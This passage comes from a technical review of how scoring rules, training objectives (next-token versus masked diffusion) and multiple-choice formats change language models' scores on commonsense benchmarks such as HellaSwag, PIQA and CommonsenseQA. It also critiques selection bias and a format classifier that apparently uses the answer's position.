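| PIQA | 66.6 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 44.8 |

As expected from the way words are split into tokens, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rises with extra masks and stops changing at four, when the masks probably cover nearly every answer. All five models tested this way gained between 3.3 and 4.6 points when the number of masks was increased to six.

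On HellaSwag, four of the five models instead scored higher with one mask than with six. *Dual-objective Language Models* suggests that the benchmark's language is simpler, so fewer words split into several tokens. HellaSwag may also partly reward noticing awkward wording in its wrong endings, which a language model wrote, and context on both sides would help with that. The same models also did best with one mask on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The fifth model, trained mostly on the autoregressive objective, gained 1.2 points on HellaSwag from six masks. The best rule for a benchmark can thus depend on how the model was trained, even within one family.

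The same study compared pseudo-log-likelihood with the sampled variational bound. The model in the table scored 47.4% on HellaSwag with the pseudo-log-likelihood and 41.0% with the bound (29.8 and 21.3 after correcting for chance). The gaps were smaller on PIQA (68.4% against 66.0%) and CommonsenseQA (47.3% against 46.2%). On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, the model scored about half a point higher with the bound.

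The comparison is tilted toward the pseudo-log-likelihood, because its score on each task is the better of its results with one mask and with six. With one mask, it would have scored 43.5% on CommonsenseQA, below the bound. On HellaSwag, it beats the bound by at least 3.8 points with either number of masks. Some of that margin may come from noise in the bound, because the study used the version with $t$. In that version, the number of masked tokens varies randomly even when the values of $t$ are evenly spaced, and random errors in the scores pull accuracy toward the level of random guessing.

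### Letting the model read the question in both directions

A related experiment kept the same scoring formula but changed how the network processes the question. A model also trained with the masked objective can process the whole question in both directions and then score the answer from left to right.

For a model that saw its training text once, this scoring change raised the CommonsenseQA score from 48.1% to 52.0% (35.1 to 40.0 chance-corrected), a gain of about 48 correct answers out of 1,221 questions. Scores on the other commonsense benchmarks rose much less: PIQA from 70.5% to 71.1%, Social IQa from 42.9% to 43.5%, and HellaSwag from 48.3% to 48.4%. For a model trained on 128 repetitions of a smaller text, the HellaSwag score fell by 1.4 points while the CommonsenseQA score rose by 3.0.

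### Guidance

LLaDA's developers also used classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The network makes each prediction twice, once normally and once with part of the input hidden, and the tester exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{guided}} = \ell_{\text{hidden}} + (1 + w)\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{hidden}}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. With $w = 0$, the result is the ordinary prediction. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, the hidden part is the question, so a larger $w$ penalizes answers that are likely regardless of the question.

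*Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaDA-8B's scores without guidance, with standard guidance, and with an adaptive version that masks the visible tokens in which the model has the least confidence. On HellaSwag, the model scored 70.8% without guidance, 71.4% with the standard version and 72.6% with the adaptive one. On PIQA, the scores were 74.9%, 74.4% and 76.1%. For Dream, another diffusion model, the adaptive version raised the HellaSwag score by 1.1 points and PIQA by 0.4, but lowered WinoGrande by 0.8.

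### What a higher score can mean

None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so the gains can't come from additional knowledge. But the highest-scoring rule may not give the best estimate of what a model knows, because a rule could gain on HellaSwag by being more sensitive to machine-written phrasing, which has little to do with common sense. DUEL's scores are at least true likelihoods, whereas Nie and colleagues justify the confidence rule only by its results.

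Choosing a rule by its results also biases the reported score upward if the tester uses the same questions for both steps. Suppose two rules are equally accurate overall, but exactly one is right on 10% of the questions. With $N$ questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, and reporting the higher score adds 0.4 times that amount on average. The bias is about 0.1 percentage points on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, 0.3 on PIQA and 0.4 on CommonsenseQA. Choosing the best of five such rules roughly doubles it. The bias is smaller if one rule really is better.

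By this estimate, selection cannot explain iLLaDA's 2.3-point gain on HellaSwag or the gain from extra masks on CommonsenseQA. It could explain much of iLLaDA's gain on ARC-Challenge, where 0.6 points is seven questions.

The studies differ in how they chose their rules:

- Nie and colleagues show the confidence rule's advantage on three benchmarks, two of which also appear in their main results. They mention no separate questions for making the choice.
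- *Large Language Diffusion Models* reports LLaDA's result at the best of five values of $w$ for HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, again without mentioning separate questions.
- Li and colleagues tuned $w$ on validation sets. For HellaSwag and PIQA this may be no safeguard, because researchers usually report those benchmarks on the validation questions themselves. They also varied the share of hidden tokens on the ARC-Challenge test set, and their main result there uses the best value, 0.7.
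- Yang and colleagues chose between the two ways of sampling the bound after early experiments. The choice helped Nemotron, the competitor to their own model, and the chosen version also has a theoretical advantage.
- Turok and colleagues reported both orders on all six tasks and used no guidance. The 2.5-point average applies to the order LLaDA uses when it writes, and the 4.2 points to the better of the two.

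*Dual-objective Language Models* scored each model on each task with one mask and with six, then kept the higher score. For the model in the table of masks, this raised average accuracy over nine tasks by about 0.9 points compared with always using six. Roughly three fifths of the increase came from HellaSwag and BLiMP, which have thousands of questions and on which models mostly scored higher with one mask. The rest came from two smaller science benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions) and OpenBookQA (500). On those two, the better number of masks varied between models, as it would if the differences were due to chance. Because every model had the same two options, the bias from keeping the higher score should largely cancel when the study compares masked scores with one another. It does not cancel in comparisons with autoregressive scores, which were computed with only one rule.

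## Do models trained on the same text with different objectives differ in commonsense?

Testing whether a model learns more about everyday life from predicting the next word than from filling in blanks requires training several models on the same text and changing only the objective. Re-scoring a trained model only shows how much the scoring rule changes its score. Training several models is expensive, and the early evidence came from models that laboratories had already released.

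### Comparing released models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested GPT, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. XLNet learns to predict tokens in shuffled orders, so it uses context on both sides. The researchers turned seven tasks into sets of complete sentences and counted the sentence with the highest log-probability per word in each set as the model's answer. The table shows the original GPT and the larger version of each other model. The average covers eight test sets because one task came in two versions.

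| Model | Parameters | Training text | Winograd | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 110M | 0.8 billion tokens of books | 55.5 | 26.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 40 GB of web pages | 56.9 | 33.8 | 56.4 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 3.3 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia | 61.8 | 39.5 | 59.5 |
| XLNet-large | 340M | 33 billion tokens of books, Wikipedia, news and web pages | 63.6 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
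| RoBERTa-large | about 340M | 160 GB of books, news, web pages and stories | 69.3 | 50.0 | 67.0 |

They concluded that two-way context and more training text both help. They saw that RoBERTa's lead over GPT-2 might come from its much larger training set, so they leaned on BERT-large, which is about the size of GPT-2 medium and read less text, but did better on most of the tests. That is a sensible argument, but a good deal else differed between the models:

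- GPT-2 read web pages, while BERT read books and Wikipedia.
- BERT also trained on judging whether one passage follows another, which is not far from choosing an ending.
- Vocabulary, batch size and other settings varied. RoBERTa differs from BERT in all of these, and it dropped the task about following passages.
- Zhou and colleagues scored the GPT models by the chain rule and the others by pseudo-log-likelihood.
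- GPT wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so it probably assigns them high probabilities. This may be why it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

BERT and RoBERTa share the masked objective, yet their averages differ by 7.5 points, more than the 3.1 points between GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, which have different objectives. On the Winograd sentences, BERT-large answers only 13 more of the 273 questions correctly than GPT-2 medium. Each model combines its objective with other design choices, so no analysis of the scores can isolate the objective's effect.

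### What a gap could mean

A difference in scores between models trained on the same text with different objectives has three possible explanations. The objective may change what a model learns, in which case the gap would remain however long training continued. It may change only how fast a model learns, in which case the gap would depend on when training stopped. Or the models may have learned the same things, but the scoring rule captures less of what one of them learned.

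Learning speed is a plausible explanation for differences between models trained on the same text, because their objectives have them predict different numbers of tokens. An autoregressive model predicts every token it reads, while a masked model predicts only the hidden ones. Masked diffusion hides half of the text on average, and BERT's training hid far less.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, show that which objective scores higher can depend on how long training lasts. They trained 38 models on the same educational web text, then fine-tuned them on tasks including sentence classification and question answering. On those two tasks, the autoregressive models led for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 training steps, after which the masked models overtook them. One of the question-answering datasets, ReCoRD,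 requires commonsense reasoning, but the tests did not include HellaSwag or PIQA, where the lead might change at a different point.

Several designs can help to separate the explanations:

- Testing at many points during training distinguishes a slow learner from one that has reached its limit.
- Scoring one set of weights by two rules, as in the previous section, isolates the effect of scoring. It works best on a model that has practiced both kinds of prediction.
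- Scoring every model by the same rule keeps the formula constant, although a model with little practice at left-to-right prediction may still know more than its score suggests.
- Fine-tuning a classifier avoids comparing likelihoods, but the labeled examples teach the model something too.

The most informative experiment would combine several mixtures of objectives, several amounts of training and both ways of scoring. *Dual-objective Language Models* comes closest.

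### Fifty models with varying mixtures

The study covers 50 models, each with 470 million parameters and each trained on 32 billion tokens of English web text in total. One variable was how much of that text was new. With 1 repetition, all 32 billion tokens were distinct. With 32 repetitions, the model read 1 billion tokens 32 times, and with 128 it read 250 million tokens 128 times. The other variable was the weight $\alpha$ in the training loss,

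$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MD}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$ is the autoregressive loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MD}}$ the masked diffusion loss. In practice 256 processors trained each model together, and $\alpha$ was the share of them working on next-token prediction. A weight of 63/64 leaves four processors for masked text. An erratum adds that the training code counted the autoregressive loss double, so the real balance leaned further toward next-token prediction than $\alpha$ suggests.

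The table shows ordinary accuracy, converted from the published scores, on the three commonsense benchmarks. It also shows the chance-corrected average over all nine tasks in the study. "Two-way" means scoring by pseudo-log-likelihood with either one mask or six, whichever gave the better result on each task.

| Repetitions | Training | Scoring | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
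| 1 | autoregressive only | left to right | 48.8 | 69.7 | 46.8 | 26.1 |
| 1 | mixture, α = 63/64 | left to right | 48.3 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 26.9 |
| 32 | autoregressive only | left to right | 44.1 | 66.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| 32 | mixture, α = 3/4 | left to right | 44.8 | 68.1 | 44.9 | 23.9 |
| 32 | mixture, α = 3/4 | two-way | 45.9 | 68.7 | 46.7 | 25.3 |
| 32 | masked only | two-way | 43.1 | 63.6 | 43.2 | 21.4 |
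| 128 | autoregressive only | left to right | 31.1 | 57.9 | 25.4 | 9.4 |
| 128 | mixture, α = 1/8 | left to right | 35.7 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 19.1 |
| 128 | mixture, α = 1/8 | two-way | 43.8 | 65.9 | 44.4 | 23.0 |
| 128 | masked only | two-way | 41.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 21.0 |

When the training text is all new, adding a little masked training makes almost no difference to left-to-right scores. The model trained on the mixture answers 14 more questions correctly on PIQA and 16 more on CommonsenseQA than the model without masked training, but about 45 fewer on HellaSwag, which is much larger. This mixture was the best of those tried, so the comparison slightly favors it.

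The difference between the two objectives depends on how often the training text is repeated. The purely autoregressive and purely masked models score nearly the same at 32 repetitions but are more than 11 points apart at 128. At 128 repetitions, the autoregressive model has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted its training text so closely that it does worse on anything else, and its CommonsenseQA score is not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The masked model's average hardly changes between 32 and 128 repetitions, although the model trained with 128 repetitions had only a quarter as much distinct text.

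The best share of next-token prediction, $\alpha$, falls from 63/64 to 3/4 to 1/8 as the text is repeated more. For heavily repeated text, the study recommends choosing $\alpha$ so that next-token prediction covers the text about 16 times. This gives the best value, 1/8, at 128 repetitions, but it gives 1/2 at 32 repetitions, where 3/4 did best.

Purely autoregressive models do poorly under two-way scoring, though the study gives no figures for them. Models with $\alpha$ = 255/256 do well, even though only one of the 256 processors used in training worked on masked text, for a total of about 125 million tokens. So little text is unlikely to have added much knowledge of the world. It more likely taught the models how to use a mask and the words after it. The purely autoregressive models' low scores therefore probably reflect the scoring rule rather than a lack of common sense.

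With 16 repetitions or fewer, the purely masked models score well below the nearly autoregressive models, even under two-way scoring. The scoring rule cannot explain this gap, because it is the same for both and ought to suit the masked models better. The masked models seem to have learned less from the same 32 billion tokens. The study's training curves show them improving slowly but steadily, which suggests that slower learning explains the gap, but only longer training on fresh text could confirm this.

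The scoring method matters a lot for the mixtures. On HellaSwag, the best mixture at 128 repetitions is 9 points behind the best one at 32 under left-to-right scoring, but the same two models are only 2 points apart under two-way scoring. Someone with only the left-to-right scores would greatly overestimate how much having less text lowers performance.

### When text is scarce

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. The two types of model shared an architecture and training settings but differed in their objective and in whether the network could attend to later tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached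 3.55 after 500. The diffusion figure is a variational upper bound on the loss, so the true gap may be larger.

To describe how repetition loses its value, they used a formula from earlier work on autoregressive models:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R^{*}}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $E$ the number of passes, and $D'$ the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how quickly the benefit of rereading fades. Their fits gave about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 million tokens read 100 times are equivalent to 3.1 billion fresh tokens for an autoregressive model and 9.1 billion for a diffusion model. The formula levels off but never falls, so it cannot represent overfitting, and it fits the autoregressive results less well than the diffusion results.

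They then ran several benchmarks on the models with the lowest loss and on a larger pair trained on 500 million distinct tokens. The table shows the commonsense results, including those for COPA, in which a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Autoregressive, 100M tokens | Diffusion, 100M tokens | Autoregressive, 500M tokens | Diffusion, 500M tokens |
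|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.9 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

Among the commonsense benchmarks, only HellaSwag clearly supports Prabhudesai and colleagues' claim that diffusion models consistently outperform autoregressive ones, although the claim holds for their reading and science tests. The gaps on PIQA are four and two questions. All four models score close to chance on WinoGrande, and the COPA result reverses with more text.

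The best diffusion model on 100 million tokens used about 29 times as much computation as the best autoregressive one. Extra computation would not have helped the autoregressive model, which was already starting to overfit, so the comparison is a fair test of how far each objective can get with limited text, though not of speed. Diffusion looks unpromising for a developer with plenty of text, because ten times as much distinct text raises the computation it needs to match autoregressive training by an estimated factor of about 150.

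To look for the cause, Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried dropping connections or hiding input tokens while training autoregressive models, but neither helped. They then trained autoregressive models on the same text with its tokens in several different orders and tested them from left to right. The loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 it came close to that of diffusion. All the autoregressive models were scored the same way, so the improvement must come from training. Evidently, models learn more from each passage when they are trained on it in many orders. However, the researchers measured only loss and did not test these models on commonsense questions.

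In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) saw a similar pattern with only 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. The autoregressive model was at its best after 14,000 of 20,000 steps and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. Vicentino trained each model only once, the diffusion model had 32% more parameters, and neither model was tested on commonsense.

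### When text is plentiful

Most developers of large models train on far more text, with little repetition, and next-token prediction has generally scored better under those conditions. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) trained 24 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens for *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*. Some models were trained only to predict the next token, and others were also trained to recover hidden tokens, usually 15% of the text. The researchers scored both kinds from left to right on the commonsense benchmarks. At the largest size, the model trained only on next-token prediction led by 63.6% to 61.7% on HellaSwag, 76.2% to 75.5% on PIQA and 60.0% to 59.7% on WinoGrande. Models trained this way also had the higher average at every smaller size.

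This seems to conflict with the 50-model study, where a little masked training did no harm. The results probably differ because the two studies combined the objectives differently. Artetxe and colleagues masked tokens in the same passages they used for next-token prediction, and they suggest that the masking acted as noise. *Dual-objective Language Models* kept the passages for next-token prediction intact, and its best mixture for fresh text contained far less masked training.

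Artetxe and colleagues left purely masked models out of the commonsense comparison but included them in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the answer is a single word in the middle of the prompt. At 2.7 billion parameters, the purely masked model scored 55.6% and the autoregressive model 55.1%. At 6.7 billion, they scored 54.0% and 55.3%. After fine-tuning on six language-understanding tasks, the largest masked model averaged 91.0%, compared with 88.6% for the autoregressive model. Neither result concerns common sense, but a general weakness in masked models should have shown up in both.

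*Causal Autoregressive Diffusion Language Model* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a design between autoregressive and diffusion models. The model predicts every token from the ones before it, as an autoregressive model does, but some of those earlier tokens are masked. With 1 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it averaged 53.2% on tests without examples, over 5.7 points more than two diffusion models it was compared with. Masking alone is therefore unlikely to explain diffusion models' lower scores. The design changes both the direction of context and the number of predictions per passage, so the result does not show which change matters.

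The largest matched comparison is by Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained pairs of models on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, with almost the same recipe. Each pair had a decoder, trained to predict the next token, and an encoder, trained to recover hidden tokens, which made up 30% of the text for most of training. They then trained each finished model with the opposite objective on 50 billion more tokens, or a third of that for the largest models. They scored decoders by the chain rule and encoders with three masks in a row.

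| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M decoder | 54.3 | 71.0 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 71.8 |
| 400M encoder retrained as decoder | 45.8 | 66.9 | 45.3 | 53.9 | 63.7 |
| 400M decoder retrained as encoder | 47.7 | 66.3 | 43.4 | 56.4 | 68.9 |
| 400M encoder | 46.8 | 64.7 | 43.9 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| 1B decoder | 62.9 | 74.4 | 48.2 | 62.7 | 79.1 |
| 1B encoder retrained as decoder | 52.5 | 69.9 | 48.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
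| 1B decoder retrained as encoder | 53.0 | 70.0 | 46.3 | 62.3 | 73.3 |
| 1B encoder | 52.3 | 67.6 | 46.3 | 63.2 | 75.8 |

The Social IQa column corrects an apparent error in the published table of all models, which seems to swap the decoders' scores on Social IQa and a science quiz. That table gives the largest decoder 93.8% on Social IQa, well above the human score, but another table in the same paper gives it 48.2%. Weller and colleagues describe the decoders' gains on Social IQa as huge, but after the correction the decoders lead by less than 2 points at both sizes.

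The decoders' lead on HellaSwag grows with size, from 3.8 points at 150 million parameters to 10.6 at 1 billion. On WinoGrande, the encoders are slightly ahead at all three sizes. The scoring method may explain why the two benchmarks differ. The two versions of a WinoGrande sentence differ only in a name, so most scoring errors affect both alike and cancel out. HellaSwag's endings share little wording, so errors are less likely to cancel. Weller and colleagues say that their way of scoring encoders could be improved, particularly because encoders are poor at predicting where a text ends.

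Encoders retrained as decoders, and scored like them, still trail the original decoders on HellaSwag by 8.5 points at 400 million parameters and 10.4 at 1 billion. This suggests that scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. The retraining may have been too short, but the 50-model study suggests that a model needs little practice to handle a second kind of prediction, at least when it learns both together. The encoders had therefore probably learned less of what helps on HellaSwag.

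Retraining a 400-million-parameter decoder as an encoder lowers its HellaSwag score from 54.3% to 47.7%, about the level of a model trained as an encoder from the start. Either the retraining erased part of what the decoder had learned, or the masked scoring rule doesn't capture it. Scoring the retrained model from left to right again would help show which explanation is correct.

The comparison also doesn't settle whether the encoders would eventually catch up. With 30% of the text hidden, a 400-million-parameter encoder made only about 600 billion predictions, while its paired decoder made 2 trillion. Weller and colleagues have released checkpoints for all of these models, saved every 8.5 billion tokens. Scoring the checkpoints on HellaSwag would show whether the gap was still closing when training ended.

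## What changes when the model is shown the answer options?

Listing the options in the prompt and asking for a letter (the symbol format) can change a score far more than any of the scoring rules above. The autoregressive model Qwen3-14B-Base scores 78.9% on HellaSwag in the cloze format and 36.1% in the symbol format. With one solved example in the prompt, it scores 79.5% in the cloze format and 89.9% in the symbol format.

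### Twenty-two models in two formats

These figures come from Lee and colleagues, who tested 22 autoregressive models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Half are base models and half are tuned versions of them. They ran each model on the same eight benchmarks in both formats. The table gives average accuracy over all 22 models on the four commonsense benchmarks. The averages for one and ten examples come from the per-model results in the paper's appendix.

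| Benchmark | Format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | symbol | 34.4 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| HellaSwag | cloze | 70.8 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | symbol | 60.3 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| PIQA | cloze | 78.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| WinoGrande | symbol | 58.1 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| WinoGrande | cloze | 65.6 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | symbol | 69.4 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | cloze | 39.7 | 61.5 | 69.6 |

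Without examples, the cloze format scores 36 points higher than the symbol format on HellaSwag but 30 points lower on CommonsenseQA. The symbol format also scores 24 to 36 points higher on the other four benchmarks, which test science and general knowledge. Examples mostly help whichever format was doing worse. One example raises the average symbol score on HellaSwag by 28 points and the average cloze score on CommonsenseQA by 22, while the better format's scores hardly change.

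The 22 models average 34.4% on HellaSwag, but ten of them score within a point of the 25% expected from guessing. All six Llama and Mistral base models score between 25.1% and 25.3%. Random guessing on 10,042 questions would spread their scores more widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so these models probably give the same letter almost every time.

One of the six, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, scores 92.8% on the ARC-Challenge science questions in the symbol format, so it can answer questions with letters. The problem may be the prompts, which end with "Answer:" for the science questions but "Completion:" for HellaSwag and PIQA. After "Completion:", a base model may predict a sentence, and sentences often start with "A". When the prompt includes one example showing that a letter should follow, Mistral Small's HellaSwag score rises from 25.2% to 74.6%.

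### Why the format matters

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the tasks. A HellaSwag item is the start of a passage, and pre-training teaches an autoregressive model to continue passages, so the cloze format is almost the same task as pre-training. The symbol format turns the item into an exam question, which is much rarer in ordinary text.

Other questions make little sense without their options. One item from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, is "Poison causes harm to which of the following?", with the options a tree, a robot, a house and a car. A model that cannot see these options has no reason to expect a tree rather than a person or a dog. An option such as "none of the above" is even more of a problem, because its probability as a continuation does not measure whether the other options are wrong.

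If seeing the options were the main reason for the symbol format's lead, solved examples should not remove that lead, since they do not reveal the options for the next question. OpenBookQA fits this explanation, with a lead of about 30 points both without examples and with ten. On CommonsenseQA, however, the lead shrinks from 30 points to 4, which suggests that something else was lowering the cloze scores.

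### Linking a letter to its option

Unlike the cloze format, the symbol format requires the model to connect each letter with its option. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) includes an item that tests almost only this skill: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. A model could know that corn is yellow and still fail to produce "A". The pairing of letters with options exists only in the prompt, so the model cannot have stored it in its weights and, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) explains, has to form it while processing the text.

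Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, devised a test of whether a model follows the content of the options, regardless of whether its answers are right. They put the options of a question in every possible order, which makes 24 versions for four options, and recorded which option the model chose each time. The score is the share of versions in which it chose its most frequent option. A model that always follows the content scores 100%, even if it is always wrong, and one that always picks "A" scores 25%.

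GPT-3 failed one example by choosing "A" both when that letter stood for pizza and when it stood for French beans. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the larger InstructGPT model were far more consistent than GPT-3, although OpenAI had made both by training GPT-3 further, Codex on code and InstructGPT on following instructions.

This family of models helps separate linking from knowledge. The three models scored as follows on OpenBookQA with five examples in the prompt. The cloze column gives the best result from three ways of normalizing the scores.

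| Model | Cloze | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 83.0 |

InstructGPT is only 1 point better than GPT-3 in the cloze format but 36 points better in the symbol format. The extra training more likely taught the model to use the answer letters than added that much knowledge of science.

Lee and colleagues object that linking cannot be the whole explanation, because some models that link well still score higher on certain benchmarks in the cloze format. This pattern appears in their results without examples, clearly so for Mistral Small, although the wording of the prompt may explain that case. Their results with examples are different, especially for the stronger models.

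### The better format depends on the model

In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in both formats, always with five hand-picked examples. Each table cell gives the symbol score, then the cloze score.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa | PIQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 21.0 / 50.9 | 33.5 / 46.4 | 52.2 / 68.9 | 23.6 / 48.0 | 50.4 / 52.7 |
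| Falcon 7B | 20.2 / 73.4 | 33.9 / 60.1 | 50.5 / 79.0 | 27.7 / 79.0 | 49.0 / 71.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.1 / 74.0 | 65.9 / 63.6 | 74.0 / 80.2 | 62.4 / 83.9 | 56.1 / 74.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.9 / 69.9 | 70.2 / 62.6 | 77.3 / 81.6 | 63.8 / 81.8 | 61.6 / 76.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.2 / 75.8 | 78.9 / 65.6 | 91.6 / 83.1 | 89.1 / 89.5 | 79.6 / 84.1 |

Falcon 7B is close to chance on all five benchmarks in the symbol format, yet it scores higher than Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA in the cloze format. For models like this, the symbol format measures little besides their inability to use the option letters. For the strongest models, the cloze format is less informative than the symbol format because cloze scores level off. Llama 3 70B is 23.5 points ahead of Llama 2 13B on WinoGrande and 15.1 points ahead on CommonsenseQA in the symbol format, but only 9.2 and 1.8 points ahead in the cloze format.

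Size alone does not determine when a model learns to use the letters. StableLM 2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scores 70.4% on CommonsenseQA in the symbol format. The original OLMo 7B scores 20.8% and a later version of the same size scores 85.8%, though their cloze scores are nearly identical, at 70.8% and 70.4%. Gu and colleagues also tracked the later version's scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, during training. Its symbol score stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, then rose past its cloze score. They therefore run both formats and report the higher score for each model and task, a practice that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopts.

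In 2024, Gu and colleagues found that none of their 15 models scored higher on HellaSwag or WinoGrande in the symbol format than in the cloze format, and they wondered whether more capable models eventually would. Lee and colleagues report in their appendix that, with ten examples, eight of their 22 models do better on HellaSwag in the symbol format. These are seven Qwen3 models and the tuned version of Mistral Small, which scores 93.8% in the symbol format and 81.9% in the cloze format. On WinoGrande, Qwen3-14B-Base and both versions of Mistral Small also do better in the symbol format. Which format gives the higher score on a benchmark therefore depends on the model.

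The choice of format can also reverse a ranking. With ten examples, Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than Qwen3-8B-Base on HellaSwag in the cloze format (78.8% to 76.7%) but much lower in the symbol format (53.8% to 85.5%). Both are base models of about the same size with the same pre-training objective.

### How much of the CommonsenseQA gap comes from the prompt?

Lee and colleagues' symbol format puts "Question:" before each CommonsenseQA item and "Answer:" after it. Their cloze prompt is the question alone, so a base model has no cue that a short answer comes next. For example, the candidate "grow shorter" directly follows "Unlike young people, older people can do what?"

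The format can change which model scores higher. Without examples, Qwen3-14B-Base gets 30.7% in the cloze format, while Llama-3.2-1B, which has a fourteenth as many parameters, gets 39.2%. The larger model is unlikely to know less about everyday life, since it leads by 86.7% to 51.7% in the symbol format. With one solved example, Qwen's cloze score rises to 70.6% and Llama's to 47.7%.

Lee and colleagues also divided each log-probability by the number of tokens and did not correct for how likely an answer is without the question. Gu and colleagues, whose cloze prompts do end with "Answer:", tried both methods with five examples in the prompt. Across their 15 models, CommonsenseQA accuracy averaged 65.3% with division by tokens and 68.4% with the correction. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the models closest to those in the newer study, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 and 2.1 points.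 The lack of this correction is therefore unlikely to explain much of a 30-point gap.

The missing "Answer:" cue is a more plausible explanation, although neither study tested it separately. Robinson and colleagues included the cue in their prompts, and Codex scored 68.5% in the cloze format and 72.0% in the symbol format without any examples. This is only weak evidence, because Codex is much larger than Lee and colleagues' models and its cloze score is again the best of three normalizations. The cue seems to matter less when the prompt contains examples. With five examples and normalization by token count, Llama-3.1-8B scores 70.8% without the cue, and the slightly older Llama 3 8B scores 73.5% with it.

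Strong models that have seen several examples give a fairer estimate of how much the options help on CommonsenseQA. The symbol format then leads by 7 points for Llama 3 70B, 9 for the base version of Mistral Small, 10 for Qwen3-14B-Base and 12 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The advantage is real but much smaller than without examples. The average lead with ten examples is only 4 points because it includes small models that handle letters badly. Llama-3.2-1B's score in the symbol format falls from 51.7% with no examples to 28.7% with ten.

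### Choosing a format for each question

Lee and colleagues also propose choosing the format separately for each question. They trained a classifier, based on the small language model DeBERTaV3, to predict which format would suit a given model on each question. They derived the training labels from that model's results. If only one format led to the right answer, they normally used that format as the label. If both did, they used the format in which the model was clearly more confident, and they left out questions without a clear winner.

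The classifier raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, compared with using the better single format throughout. Lee and colleagues conclude that testing models with a fixed format often underestimates what they can do.

This conclusion has a serious problem. The paper lists the classifier's inputs as the question, the options and "the index of the answer". The last input most naturally means the position of the correct option, which nobody should have when choosing how to run a test.

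Suppose a model says "A" to everything in the symbol format. It is then right exactly when the answer is A. A classifier that knows the position can send those questions to the symbol format and all the others to the cloze format. If $s$ is the share of questions whose answer is A, and $c$ is the model's cloze accuracy, the combined accuracy is

$$s + (1 - s)\,c,$$

provided that cloze accuracy does not depend on where the answer stands in the list. For a model that always says "A", $s$ is also its symbol score. On PIQA, Llama-3.2-1B scores 49.1% in the symbol format and 76.7% in the cloze format, so the trick would yield 49.1 + 0.509 × 76.7 = 88.1%. The reported result is 88.4%.

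The same calculation works for all six base models that seem to be stuck on one letter in HellaSwag:

| Model | Symbol | Cloze | Expected from the trick | Reported with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
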